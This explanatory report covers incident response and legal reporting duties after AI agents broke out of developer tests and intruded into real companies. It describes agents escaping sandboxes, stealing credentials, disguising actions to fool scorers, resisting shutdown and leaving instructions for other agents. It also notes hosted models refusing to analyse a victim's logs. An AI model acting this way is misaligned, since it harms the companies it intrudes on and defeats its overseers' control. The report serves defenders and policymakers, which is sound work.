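The information in the middle column would have been enough to stop the tests. The right-hand column shows why a sheet needs a date and a space for "not known". A responder who assumed the residual-access entry was complete would have missed the theft that caused the emergency on 19 July.

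Hugging Face would still have had to find the right sheet among those of every company that runs agents. Its most promising clue was the OpenAI server name it found while investigating. If the sheets' restricted parts were searchable by server name, storage account or credential fingerprint, a shared call centre like CHEMTREC could look up such a clue and put the two companies in touch. The call centre would need the names in advance, and they would have to be distinctive, since many companies could have a server called "build-01".

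### Would the sheets help attackers, or the agents?

A list of every system an agent can reach would help someone planning to hijack it. A public telephone number also invites hoax calls, and a rival could report a harmless agent to get it switched off. Someone posing as a victim might ask for logs containing private data.

Agents with internet access could read the sheets too. An agent that knew which scheduled jobs its operator would check could hide a new job elsewhere. The UK Institute's agents found and followed instructions that another agent had left on GitHub, and the Vienna database includes agents that interfered with attempts to shut them down. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown.

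Dividing the sheet into public and restricted parts addresses most of this. An attacker could guess most of the public part, such as the advice to revoke an agent's tokens, and revocation works even if the agent expects it. The damaging details are in the restricted part, which the operator should store where its agents have no access. An ordinary internal folder would be a poor choice, since OpenAI's agents got into the company's own storage in July.

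Someone has to decide quickly who may see the restricted part. Registering responders in advance would suit large hosting providers and national response teams, but it would have excluded Sinan Can Demir, the student who spotted the malware on GitHub. The railroads' AskRail app had the same weakness at East Palestine. It would be better to ask an unregistered caller for something from the incident itself, such as the agent's identifier, a log entry or the fingerprint of a stolen credential. The operator can compare this with its records and, if it matches, stop the agent before deciding how much to tell the caller.

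## Stopping an agent from outside: official guidance and a worked exercise

On 16 October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that exceed their instructions. The agencies wrote them after several developers' models had broken into real organisations during tests that summer. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the practices the government's most detailed guidance yet on securing test environments.

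### The ten practices

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check and protect the monitors themselves |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
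| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Four days later, NSA (2026) urged every organisation that uses these systems to adopt the practices and described them as particularly crucial for network defenders. But most of the technical measures require control over the agent. They include limiting its permissions, restricting its network access and keeping agents from exchanging messages outside their intended channels.

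**Evidence and shutdown.** Practices 5 and 6 depend on work that the agencies list under preparation. A developer should write a policy for responding to defined scenarios and build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly. It should also map where an agent could persist, especially any route for copying a model or running it unmonitored. Johnson adds that the agencies want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks.

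The agencies list evidence first and shutdown second, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises the two as a sequence. But a developer whose agents are attacking someone can't wait to finish analysing the evidence before stopping them. It makes more sense to save whatever the shutdown would destroy, stop the agents and then analyse the evidence.

Practices 8 to 10 cover reporting to affected parties, the government, and the public. An affected company needs to know early which credentials to revoke and which systems the agents reached, even if some of that information later turns out to be wrong. A government agency can connect reports from companies that have never heard of each other. The public account can wait until publishing it won't help an attacker. All three practices are voluntary, although some laws separately require reports.

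The agencies also ask developers to set up channels through which affected third parties can report incidents, and to run drills that include reporting. They want criteria for recognising near-misses, which are events that did not become control incidents but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

### A script for developers, and little for victims

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". He co-founded Mitiga, which sells threat detection and incident response to companies that use cloud services, so he has a commercial interest in potential victims feeling unprepared.

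He is right about who the practices are for. A developer that followed all ten would give victims somewhere to report, coordinate with the victims it knew about and have rehearsed both, which would be a real improvement on what happened in July. But a victim that doesn't know whose agent it faces has no developer to report to, and the practices don't list steps such a victim can take by itself.

Victims do have more general guidance. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) covers all kinds of security incidents, and CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) gives civilian federal agencies a standard procedure. On 3 December, the same day as the TechRadar criticism, Eddy reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026) that CISA had issued guidance for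 defenders facing more AI-driven attacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May workshop attended by more than 400 people, lists plans to update the general incident guidance and improve evidence collection and information sharing. NIST also intends to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but these categories may not cover a hosting provider or a company whose password an agent has stolen.

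Johnson reports a separate complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established incident-response firms. Understanding why an agent attacked someone takes expertise in AI models that few established firms have. But such a firm might be more useful to the victims, because it routinely contacts other companies hit by the same intruder.

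### An exercise: one server, two stolen credentials

Suppose that at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the security team at a payroll company notices that one of the company's service accounts (accounts used by software rather than people) is reading files it has never opened before. The requests are coming from a server at a hosting provider the company does no business with.

Meanwhile, a code-sharing platform sees that one user's token is being used to copy private repositories to the same address. The speed and variety of the requests suggest that an AI agent is making them. Neither company knows who rents the server, and neither yet knows that the other is affected.

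The payroll company sends the host the server's address, a few log lines and the exact times with their time zone. The times matter because cloud providers reassign addresses. The payroll company and the platform then start work on their own systems without waiting for an answer. The steps below are in the order each organisation should normally take them, but all three can work at once.

### Isolate, pause or power off

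The host can stop the agent's work at both companies with one action, and it has three ways to do so.

The host can **isolate** the server by changing the network rules so that it can't reach anything except, perhaps, an investigator's computer. If the model runs in a developer's data centre, this also separates the scaffold from the model, so the agent can't choose any new actions. A command that has already started, such as a script deleting files, will keep running. Some cloud firewalls also leave existing connections open when a rule changes, so the host has to close those separately.

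The hosting company can **pause** the server, which freezes the processor and leaves the memory intact. This is usually the best choice for a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, because nothing on it can run while the host makes copies. If the customer rents a whole physical machine, the host generally can't pause it and can only disconnect it or switch it off. Many hosts also can't pause a virtual machine that has its own graphics chips, and an agent running its own model would probably be on one of those.

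The host can **power off** the server. This ends every process but erases the memory and, on some cloud servers, temporary disks. If the customer encrypted the main disk, the host may be unable to read it after shutdown. The host should therefore power off the server only if the harm is continuing and neither isolating nor pausing the server will stop it.

The host knows the customer's name and has to decide whether to call before isolating the server. It is safer to isolate the server first, because that stops a hostile customer from using it, and an innocent customer can still help afterwards. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which did not involve an attacker. That figure is weak evidence that this customer is innocent, because the incidents date from 1988 to 2021 and include problems such as discrimination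 and user error, whereas this customer's server is using stolen passwords.

### Save memory and logs

The host should copy the memory before the disk, because memory is the easiest evidence to lose. Memory may contain the agent's goal, its latest exchanges with the model and the stolen credentials in readable form. It may also contain the key that the scaffold uses to reach the model. That key is especially useful because it shows which provider to call, and the provider can use it to find the operator's account.

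The host's traffic records list the other addresses the server has contacted, and may be the only evidence of further victims. Many hosts delete such records automatically after a set period, so someone has to suspend the deletion.

The host can make a sealed copy of a disk without reading it, which preserves the evidence while lawyers work out what its staff may read. That depends on the contract and local law, and the customer may be a victim too, like the Modal customer whose container OpenAI's agents took over.

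The payroll company and the platform need to save their own logs, preferably somewhere the compromised accounts can't reach. This should take minutes. If it would take longer, they should cut the access first, since most of their logs will still be there afterwards. A team that wants an AI model's help with the analysis should have one it can run itself, because hosted models refused to examine Hugging Face's logs.

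### Suspend accounts, then revoke credentials and live sessions

The platform's user is probably a victim whose token the agent has stolen. Suspending the account locks the user out too, but a short suspension is reasonable while staff contact them, because the platform can't yet tell whether the agent also has the password. Staff should not rely on an email address that the agent may be reading. They should also avoid deleting the account, since that could remove its history and the agent's posts, which investigators will need.

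Suspending an account doesn't always end its sessions. When a user or program logs in, many services issue a session token, a signed pass with an expiry time. To save time, these services often check the token's signature and expiry time without looking up the account. In that case, a one-hour token issued at 17:00 will work until 18:00 even if an administrator suspends the account at 17:01.

Responders have to revoke live sessions separately. Some services keep a list of cancelled tokens, and others can reject every token issued before a chosen time. A service that can do neither may have to replace its signing key, which logs out all its customers.

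The order matters because the agent can log in again and get a new session if the platform ends the current one while the account is still active. Replacement credentials should come last, because if the agent can still read the file from which it took the old key, it will also have any new key the payroll company puts there.

### What an hour's delay costs

Hugging Face recovered records of 7,677 actions that the agents took on 11 July, the busiest day of the intrusion. That is an average of about 320 an hour, or one every 11 seconds. At that rate, agents could take about 320 more actions if a token kept working for an hour after its account was disabled.

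| Delay | Further actions at the average rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 160 |
| 1 hour | 320 |
| 5.5 hours, OpenAI's delay between its alert and the start of its shutdown | 1,760 |
| 12 hours, the longest session that some cloud services allow | 3,840 |

OpenAI's new time limits for handling alerts add up to an hour, so agents working at this rate could take another 320 actions before OpenAI paused them.

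The average assumes a steady pace throughout the day, although agents probably worked in bursts. It covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the true rate was probably higher. It also combines the work of hundreds of agents using many credentials, so a single leftover token might have permitted far fewer than 320 actions. Nor does it show how fast one agent can work. An agent deleted the PocketOS database in nine seconds, which is shorter than the average interval between actions.

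Most importantly, the average counts every action equally. Reading a file and creating an administrator account each count as one action, but creating the account can make the rest of the response useless. If the agent issues itself another credential in its first minute, revoking the original an hour later doesn't end its access. The agent keeps that access until someone finds and revokes the new credential.

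An agent's speed weakens the case for waiting before cutting off its access. Security teams facing a human intruder sometimes watch quietly for days so that they can find every route in and close them all at once. They worry that closing one route will prompt the intruder to open another, as happened at Hugging Face. But at the July rate, two days of watching would allow an agent more than 15,000 further actions. In the exercise, the companies know of two stolen credentials and one server, so they should cut off all three as soon as they can and expect to have to do it again.

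### Block outbound traffic and call the model provider

The host stops traffic to and from the agent's own machine by isolating the server. But the agent may also have left a program on one of the computers that the service account could reach, where it could send files out or wait for new instructions. The safest rule is for the payroll company to block all outbound connections from those computers except to a short list of destinations the business needs. The company should also record every connection it blocks, because outbound traffic can reveal an agent, as it did at the UK AI Security Institute.

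The next call is to the company that provides the model. The host may know which one it is from the traffic records, which would show frequent connections to a developer's servers. The responders should ask for three things:

- suspension of the account that the agent is using
- preservation of the model's inputs and replies
- a check for other agents running under the same account

The last request may be the most valuable, because if the operator has copies of the agent on servers elsewhere, the model provider may be the only company that can see them all.

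The responders can send the server's address, the times and, if they have it, a fingerprint of the access key so that the provider can verify the report. A developer following the October practices would have a channel for such a report, but it would help on a Friday evening only if someone were monitoring it.

This step comes late because it is the least certain to work. MJ Rathbun's operator had switched the agent between several providers' models, and a scaffold can switch automatically when one provider refuses service. The companies should have closed their own systems by then, so the attack on them should not resume even if the provider is slow or the agent finds another model.

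### Look for residual access

The agent is now offline and its known credentials don't work, but the responders still have to find out what could restart the incident.

A practical method is to start with the stolen accounts and list everything they created or changed since the first suspicious action. Some of those things, such as a new key or a scheduled job, will be able to act by themselves. The responders then list everything that each of those created or changed, and repeat this until they find nothing new. The search should cover activity from well before the first alert, because an intruder may have spent days preparing, as happened at Hugging Face.

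| Organisation | What may remain |
|---|---|
| Host | Other servers, saved disk images and scheduled launches on the same customer account |
| Payroll company | New accounts and keys, scheduled jobs, programs that run at startup, rules that forward email |
| Platform | Additional access keys, permissions granted to outside applications, automated jobs in repositories, instructions planted for other AI agents |

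The platform has to read some of its findings as text, because a search for malware or stolen keys could miss a message in ordinary English, like those the UK Institute's agents left on GitHub.

Changing passwords is often not enough. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes a test attack by CISA on a government services body. The attackers registered their own computer account and obtained digital certificates in the names of privileged users. These certificates can keep working after those users change their passwords, so a security team has to find and revoke them separately.

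### Decide when to reopen

The agencies' practice 7 is to verify containment before agents resume. It addresses the mistake OpenAI made in July, when it restarted its tests with a rebuilt package server and agents got out through the server again. A third-party responder has no agents to restart, but it has to decide when to reopen accounts and connections.

The payroll company should know how the agent obtained the service account's credential, because otherwise the replacement may leak in the same way. The company should also have replaced every credential the agent could have read, even without proof that the agent took it, and have completed a search for residual access that left no new leads to follow.

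The revoked credentials can then help reveal other copies of the agent. If someone keeps the logs of failed logins and sees an attempt to use the old token on Sunday, another copy is probably running somewhere. A weekend without attempts is weaker evidence that no copy remains, because a job scheduled to run monthly could go weeks without trying to log in. The payroll company can reopen in stages, starting with whatever it needs most, and watch closely for at least as long as the longest interval between runs of any scheduled job on its systems.

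The host also has to consider the customer who is paying for the server. If the customer turns out to be a victim, the host should help them start a clean machine and keep the old one sealed. If the customer can't explain what happened, the host has little reason to turn the server back on.

### When the agent runs on its operator's own hardware

The exercise assumes a host and a model provider, but an operator could run an open-weight model on a computer at home. Then no developer could withdraw the model, and no hosting company could freeze the machine. The operator's internet provider could cut the connection, but it may be reluctant to act on a stranger's report, and the operator could reconnect through a phone.

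The two victims still control their own systems, so they can revoke the credentials, end the sessions, block the agent's address and search for what it left behind. Blocking the address is the weakest measure because the operator can easily get a new one. Finding and stopping the operator becomes a matter for the police.

Operators of this kind may depend on other companies more than they seem to. The most capable open-weight models need specialised chips in larger numbers than most people own, so many operators will rent the hardware from a hosting company. An agent also needs accounts or services through which to act. If it keeps stolen files in a storage account, publishes from a website or buys services with a payment card, the company that provides each one can shut it off. The operator can replace them, but every replacement takes time and may leave new evidence.

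### When copies run at several hosts

If the same agent is running at four hosts, isolating one server leaves three copies running. The payroll company should therefore revoke the credentials before contacting hosts, because revocation stops every copy from using those credentials. This order is also safer when responders don't know how many copies there are.

The hosts should ideally act within a few minutes of one another, because a copy that loses contact with the others might move its files or start replacements. But hosts compete and may have legal limits on sharing customer details. The victim can coordinate them without exchanging customer names by sending each host its own address and times, and an agreed minute to act. If one host doesn't answer, the others should not wait for it.

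A machine may also no longer exist by the time its host reads an abuse report. Hugging Face's intruder, for example, worked from many temporary environments. The host can still look up who rented the machine and check whether the same customer has started others, which is another reason to save the records before they expire too.

### When a shutdown harms innocent customers

Suppose the payroll company's service account also pays 40,000 people at midnight. If the security team suspends the account, the agent stops, but nobody gets their wages. The team may be able to restrict the account's credential to the company's own payroll server, so that the rented server gets an error while the payments go out. This would fail if the agent also controlled the payroll server, so the team would have to know whether it did before choosing this option.

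Saul, of Amazon Web Services, recommends that organisations draw up a decision tree for this before an incident. It should show what the organisation can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. He also recommends mapping where data goes and writing down how each system fails. For the payroll company, this would mean knowing in advance which accounts the midnight run depends on.

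The host may face the same choice on a larger scale. Several customers can share a physical machine or an internet address, so cutting off either could disconnect a clinic along with the agent. A host can usually pause one virtual machine without affecting the others. If it can't, it has to weigh the outage it would cause against the harm the agent might do. The outage is easier to justify if it is short and reversible and the agent is destroying data. If the agent has only been reading public pages, the host has time to look for a narrower measure.

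Someone has to make that judgment late on a Friday, and may fear losing their job whichever way it goes. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, raised this problem in comments to Security Magazine about a new incident plan. He wanted plans to state who may order a network shutdown and what political protection that person has. An on-call engineer who is technically able to isolate a server but has no assurance of support will probably look for a manager first. At the July rate, the agent could take about 50 more actions for every ten minutes the engineer spends looking.

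### What drills and test attacks have found

CISA ran its test attack on the government services body at the same time as one on a water utility. It used the same methods at both, so the results give a rare comparison of two security teams facing the same methods. The attackers were human specialists, so the results don't show how defenders would do against an AI agent.

According to IntelFusions, one team caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The other team never responded, because it couldn't pick out the real alarms among thousands of false ones. An agent working at the average rate of 11 July could take about 107 actions in 20 minutes.

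Yet CISA's attackers took control of the entire Windows network at both organisations and reached the systems each considered most sensitive. Isolating a machine doesn't cancel the credentials an intruder has already taken from it. At the government services body, these included passwords stored in plain text and cloud keys that never expired. The fast team's record therefore supports isolating quickly and, just as strongly, continuing to the later steps.

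At the organisation that never responded, CISA's attackers read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them. An AI agent with the same access could monitor that email continuously. Responders should therefore agree in advance on a channel that compromised accounts can't reach, and discuss any intrusion there. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, reported that CISA saw lessons in the two attacks for many other organisations.

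Communications can also fail without an intruder. When Cloudflare had a major outage in November 2025, its public status page also went down, and its staff at first misidentified the cause. Security Magazine's commentary attributes this partly to the breakdown in communication. A useful drill would take away the participants' usual chat and email, since those may be unavailable or unsafe during a real incident.

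CISA also ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, in which participants talked through an imaginary case. It used them to write a playbook on sharing information, which it published in January 2025. No published drill appears to have tested whether a host, a victim and a platform with no prior relationship can stop the same agent together, as the Friday exercise requires.

Such a drill would cost little. The organisers could rent a server, give a harmless script two test credentials and hide five leftovers, such as a scheduled job and an extra key. They could then measure how long the payroll company took to reach someone at the host with authority to isolate the server, when the last session stopped working and how many of the five leftovers the teams found. Saul has observed that the teams that respond well "aren't faster" but did the preparation when it was boring.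 The drill could test this by timing the same teams before and after they listed the accounts they could safely suspend.

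## Who is legally obliged to inform whom

In the Friday exercise, the payroll company asks a hosting provider and an AI developer for help, but almost no law entitles it to an answer. Most incident-reporting laws require a company to notify a government office or, if it was hacked, its own customers. When OpenAI realised on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, no statute clearly required it to tell Hugging Face.

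These are the main duties as of December 2026:

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What an affected outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may die or be seriously hurt | State emergency office; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | Nothing |
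| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | Same definition | 72 hours, or 24 in the same emergencies | State financial regulator; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Nothing |
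| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Providers of those systems | "Serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market regulator | Nothing |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation in charge of the data | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | A warning, for people at high risk |
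| California breach law | Businesses holding residents' data | Theft of certain personal data | 30 days | Residents; the attorney general if over 500 are affected | A notice, for those residents |
| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large companies in listed sectors | "Significant incident" | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72, final report a month later | National response team or regulator | A notice to the service's customers, where appropriate |
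| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Companies that CISA's final rule covers, once it takes effect | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | CISA | Nothing |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosting services | A notice of illegal content | A timely decision | Whoever sent the notice, and the customer | An acknowledgement and a decision |

### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a few companies have the chips to do. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of four things:

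1. Someone gets at the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

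A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The agents at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so only the deception category could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divided that category into three requirements and found each one debatable.

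**Deception.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. METR and Redwood Research later found that some agents had disguised actions to fool the automatic scorer, but a court might not count a scorer as part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as expressly excluded under the law's evaluation exception. Arnold and Llerena disagree because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on set problems, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the exception's wording better.

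**Catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest requirement to meet. The conduct that the statute says can create a catastrophic risk includes carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The agents did both. But the conduct must also create a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, and stealing test material falls far short of that.

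OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

A report would not have helped Hugging Face much. It has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The Office may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 doesn't provide for telling the victim, and the public cannot obtain the report through a records request. Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, since members of the public may do so, but the Office only has to review reports from developers.

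### New York's unpublished contact list

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours after the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Penalties reach $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can sue for them, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not sue under the Act.

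The Act also requires each large developer to give the state the names and contact details of three people who must answer government inquiries. New York will therefore hold something close to the telephone list that responders lack, but responders won't be able to see it because the state's public list of developers will omit those details. The regulator may add reporting requirements, including plans for sharing information after an incident, and could use that power to create a route for victims.

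Both states require developers releasing a model to publish a way for people to contact them. An unattended web form would probably be enough. Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, with the same definition of a critical safety incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

### Whether a deadline would have helped

If all these duties had applied to OpenAI in July, much would depend on when the time limits began to run. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely intruder on 20 July, but its staff had known since 27 June that agents in the test were using an internal server to reach other systems.

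| Deadline | Counting from 20 July | Counting from 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | 30 June |
| EU code of practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | 2 July |
| California, 15 days | 4 August | 12 July |

OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, before any of the dates in the middle column. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so only a duty to report near-misses could have led to a report before the break-in. The regulator receiving that report, like OpenAI, would not have known that Hugging Face would be the target. But the report might still have led someone to ask why the test was running again a week later.

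### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the deadline in Article 55, "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

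A voluntary code of practice gives providers one way to comply, and its safety chapter sets deadlines for a first report:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as theft of its weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

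The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The provider should identify the victims in its records, but the code doesn't require it to notify them.

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion but that developers may not have to report future ones. The Act's wording leaves at least two points open, one of which is whether the intrusion caused the kind of harm that must be reported. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is hardly critical infrastructure like a power grid, so a duty to report would have to rest on serious harm to property or on a breach of rights such as data protection. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, which might count as harm to property. The code's separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches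 also suggests that its drafters expected companies to report them.

The other open question is whether the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a provider puts a model on the market applies here. It might cover OpenAI's unreleased research model but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for staying silent, although the outsider would have suffered much the same harm.

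*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before going public. Two days later, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The reporting duty had taken effect a year before those powers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. In July, therefore, the AI Office could not yet fine a provider for breaching that duty.

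In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after finding their voluntary documents insufficient. The requests, first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Nothing published about the requests mentions how the companies notified victims. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

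Two other OpenAI cases show that the duty to report is unsettled. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Hennis (2026) doubted that the Act required the report, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, the Ruby programming language's package registry, although the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

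The Act's second incident-reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. The provider must report an incident to the regulator in the country where it happened, and the company using the system must tell the provider. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the duty applies to almost no systems yet. Even after those dates, it usually would not cover a general coding or hacking agent.

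### Duties that fall on the hacked company

Older security laws require the organisation whose systems or data were breached to report the breach. In July, that organisation was Hugging Face, which knew less about the intruder than OpenAI did.

Under the GDPR, the organisation in charge of personal data has 72 hours from learning of a breach to tell its data protection authority. Hugging Face has not published enough to show whether the internal database that the agents read held personal data. If it did, and the company learned this on Saturday 11 July, the deadline was Tuesday 14 July. But on 16 July the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data, so the 72 hours may have started later or not at all. Its report to law enforcement would not have met this duty, because a data protection authority is a different body.

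California's breach law covers narrower categories of data, such as a name with a Social Security number or an email address with its password. It also requires a business that holds another business's data to notify the owner immediately when someone steals it. The GDPR has a similar rule for contractors. These rules are precedents for requiring one company to inform another, but they apply only where the two already have a relationship.

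The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and many other companies to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people. Hugging Face hosts other people's software and has an office in Paris, so it might well count as a cloud provider. If it does, the 24-hour deadline would have applied, because an intruder with administrative access to several clusters could have caused severe disruption. But NIS2 takes effect through national laws, and France missed the October 2024 deadline for passing one.

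Of these security laws, NIS2 also comes closest to requiring companies to warn outsiders. A company must, where appropriate, tell its customers about a significant incident, and must tell customers who may be affected by a serious threat what they can do about it. Hugging Face did this when it advised users to replace their tokens. OpenAI would have had no such duty to Hugging Face, since Hugging Face was the target of its agents and not a customer of the service involved.

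The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered companies to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finalizing it and moved its target to May 2026. The duty again falls on victims, so a developer covered by the rule would have to report an intrusion into its own network, but not one its agents had carried out elsewhere.

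### Telling a host, and getting an answer

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more rights when they report a problem than any law on AI does. Anyone can notify a hosting service of illegal content, and the service must acknowledge the notice, decide on it in a timely and careful way, and tell the sender the result. The notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, usually a web address. The Act applies to services offered in the EU even if the company is based elsewhere.

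The procedure suits a case like the malicious code that the UK AI Security Institute's agents put on GitHub. A maintainer could have sent the addresses of the repositories and expected a decision. It works poorly for a rented server that is attacking a payroll company, because the harm comes from the server's activity rather than from something stored at an address. The payroll company can still report stolen files on the server if it knows they are there.

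A host is generally not liable for illegal material that a customer stores if it doesn't know about the material, or acts quickly once it does. A sufficiently clear notice gives the host that knowledge, so it can lose this protection if it doesn't then act quickly. Hosts must also tell police about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but credential theft would seldom qualify.

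The notice doesn't entitle the sender to learn who the customer is. US law generally forbids a hosting provider to give a private party the contents of a customer's communications, though the provider can disclose the customer's name. Privacy policies and EU data protection law often prevent the provider from disclosing even the name. The victim can sue an unknown defendant and ask the court to order the provider to reveal the name, but getting the order will take weeks or months.

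### Contracts, and the cost of suspending the wrong customer

Responders depend heavily on contracts they have not signed, such as a host's terms of service. These terms usually make customers responsible for everything done through their accounts, forbid attacks on other systems, and let the host suspend an account without warning in an emergency. The law firm Lowenstein suggested in August that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate legal claim in these incidents, and noted that the UK Institute's agents had violated GitHub's terms. A breach of terms is easier to prove than a crime because the platform does not have to show what the agent or its operator intended.

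A host that suspends an innocent customer may owe compensation, which standard terms typically cap at what the customer paid over the previous year. A customer paying $500 a month could claim at most $6,000, even if an hour offline cost it ten times as much. A bank or hospital would probably have negotiated a higher cap and a right to advance warning. Under the Digital Services Act, the host must also give the customer its reasons for a suspension based on illegal content or a breach of terms.

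In the EU, a host that waits too long may lose its protection from liability for stored material. In the United States, the payroll company would have to prove that the host owed it a duty of care, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who has no contract with the defendant. But the host could lose other customers, and its own suppliers might cut it off for tolerating attacks.

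For an ordinary customer, a mistaken suspension that is short and reversible therefore usually does less harm than leaving a compromised server running. Hosts could reduce the risk further by stating in their terms that they may isolate a server for a few hours while they check a credible report of an intrusion. They could also promise to preserve the customer's data and to reply by a set time to whoever made the report.

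Contracts can also impose a duty to notify, but only between the parties. A company buying an AI agent can require the seller to call within an hour if the agent gets into the wrong system. If that system belongs to a third party, the contract doesn't entitle them to a call.

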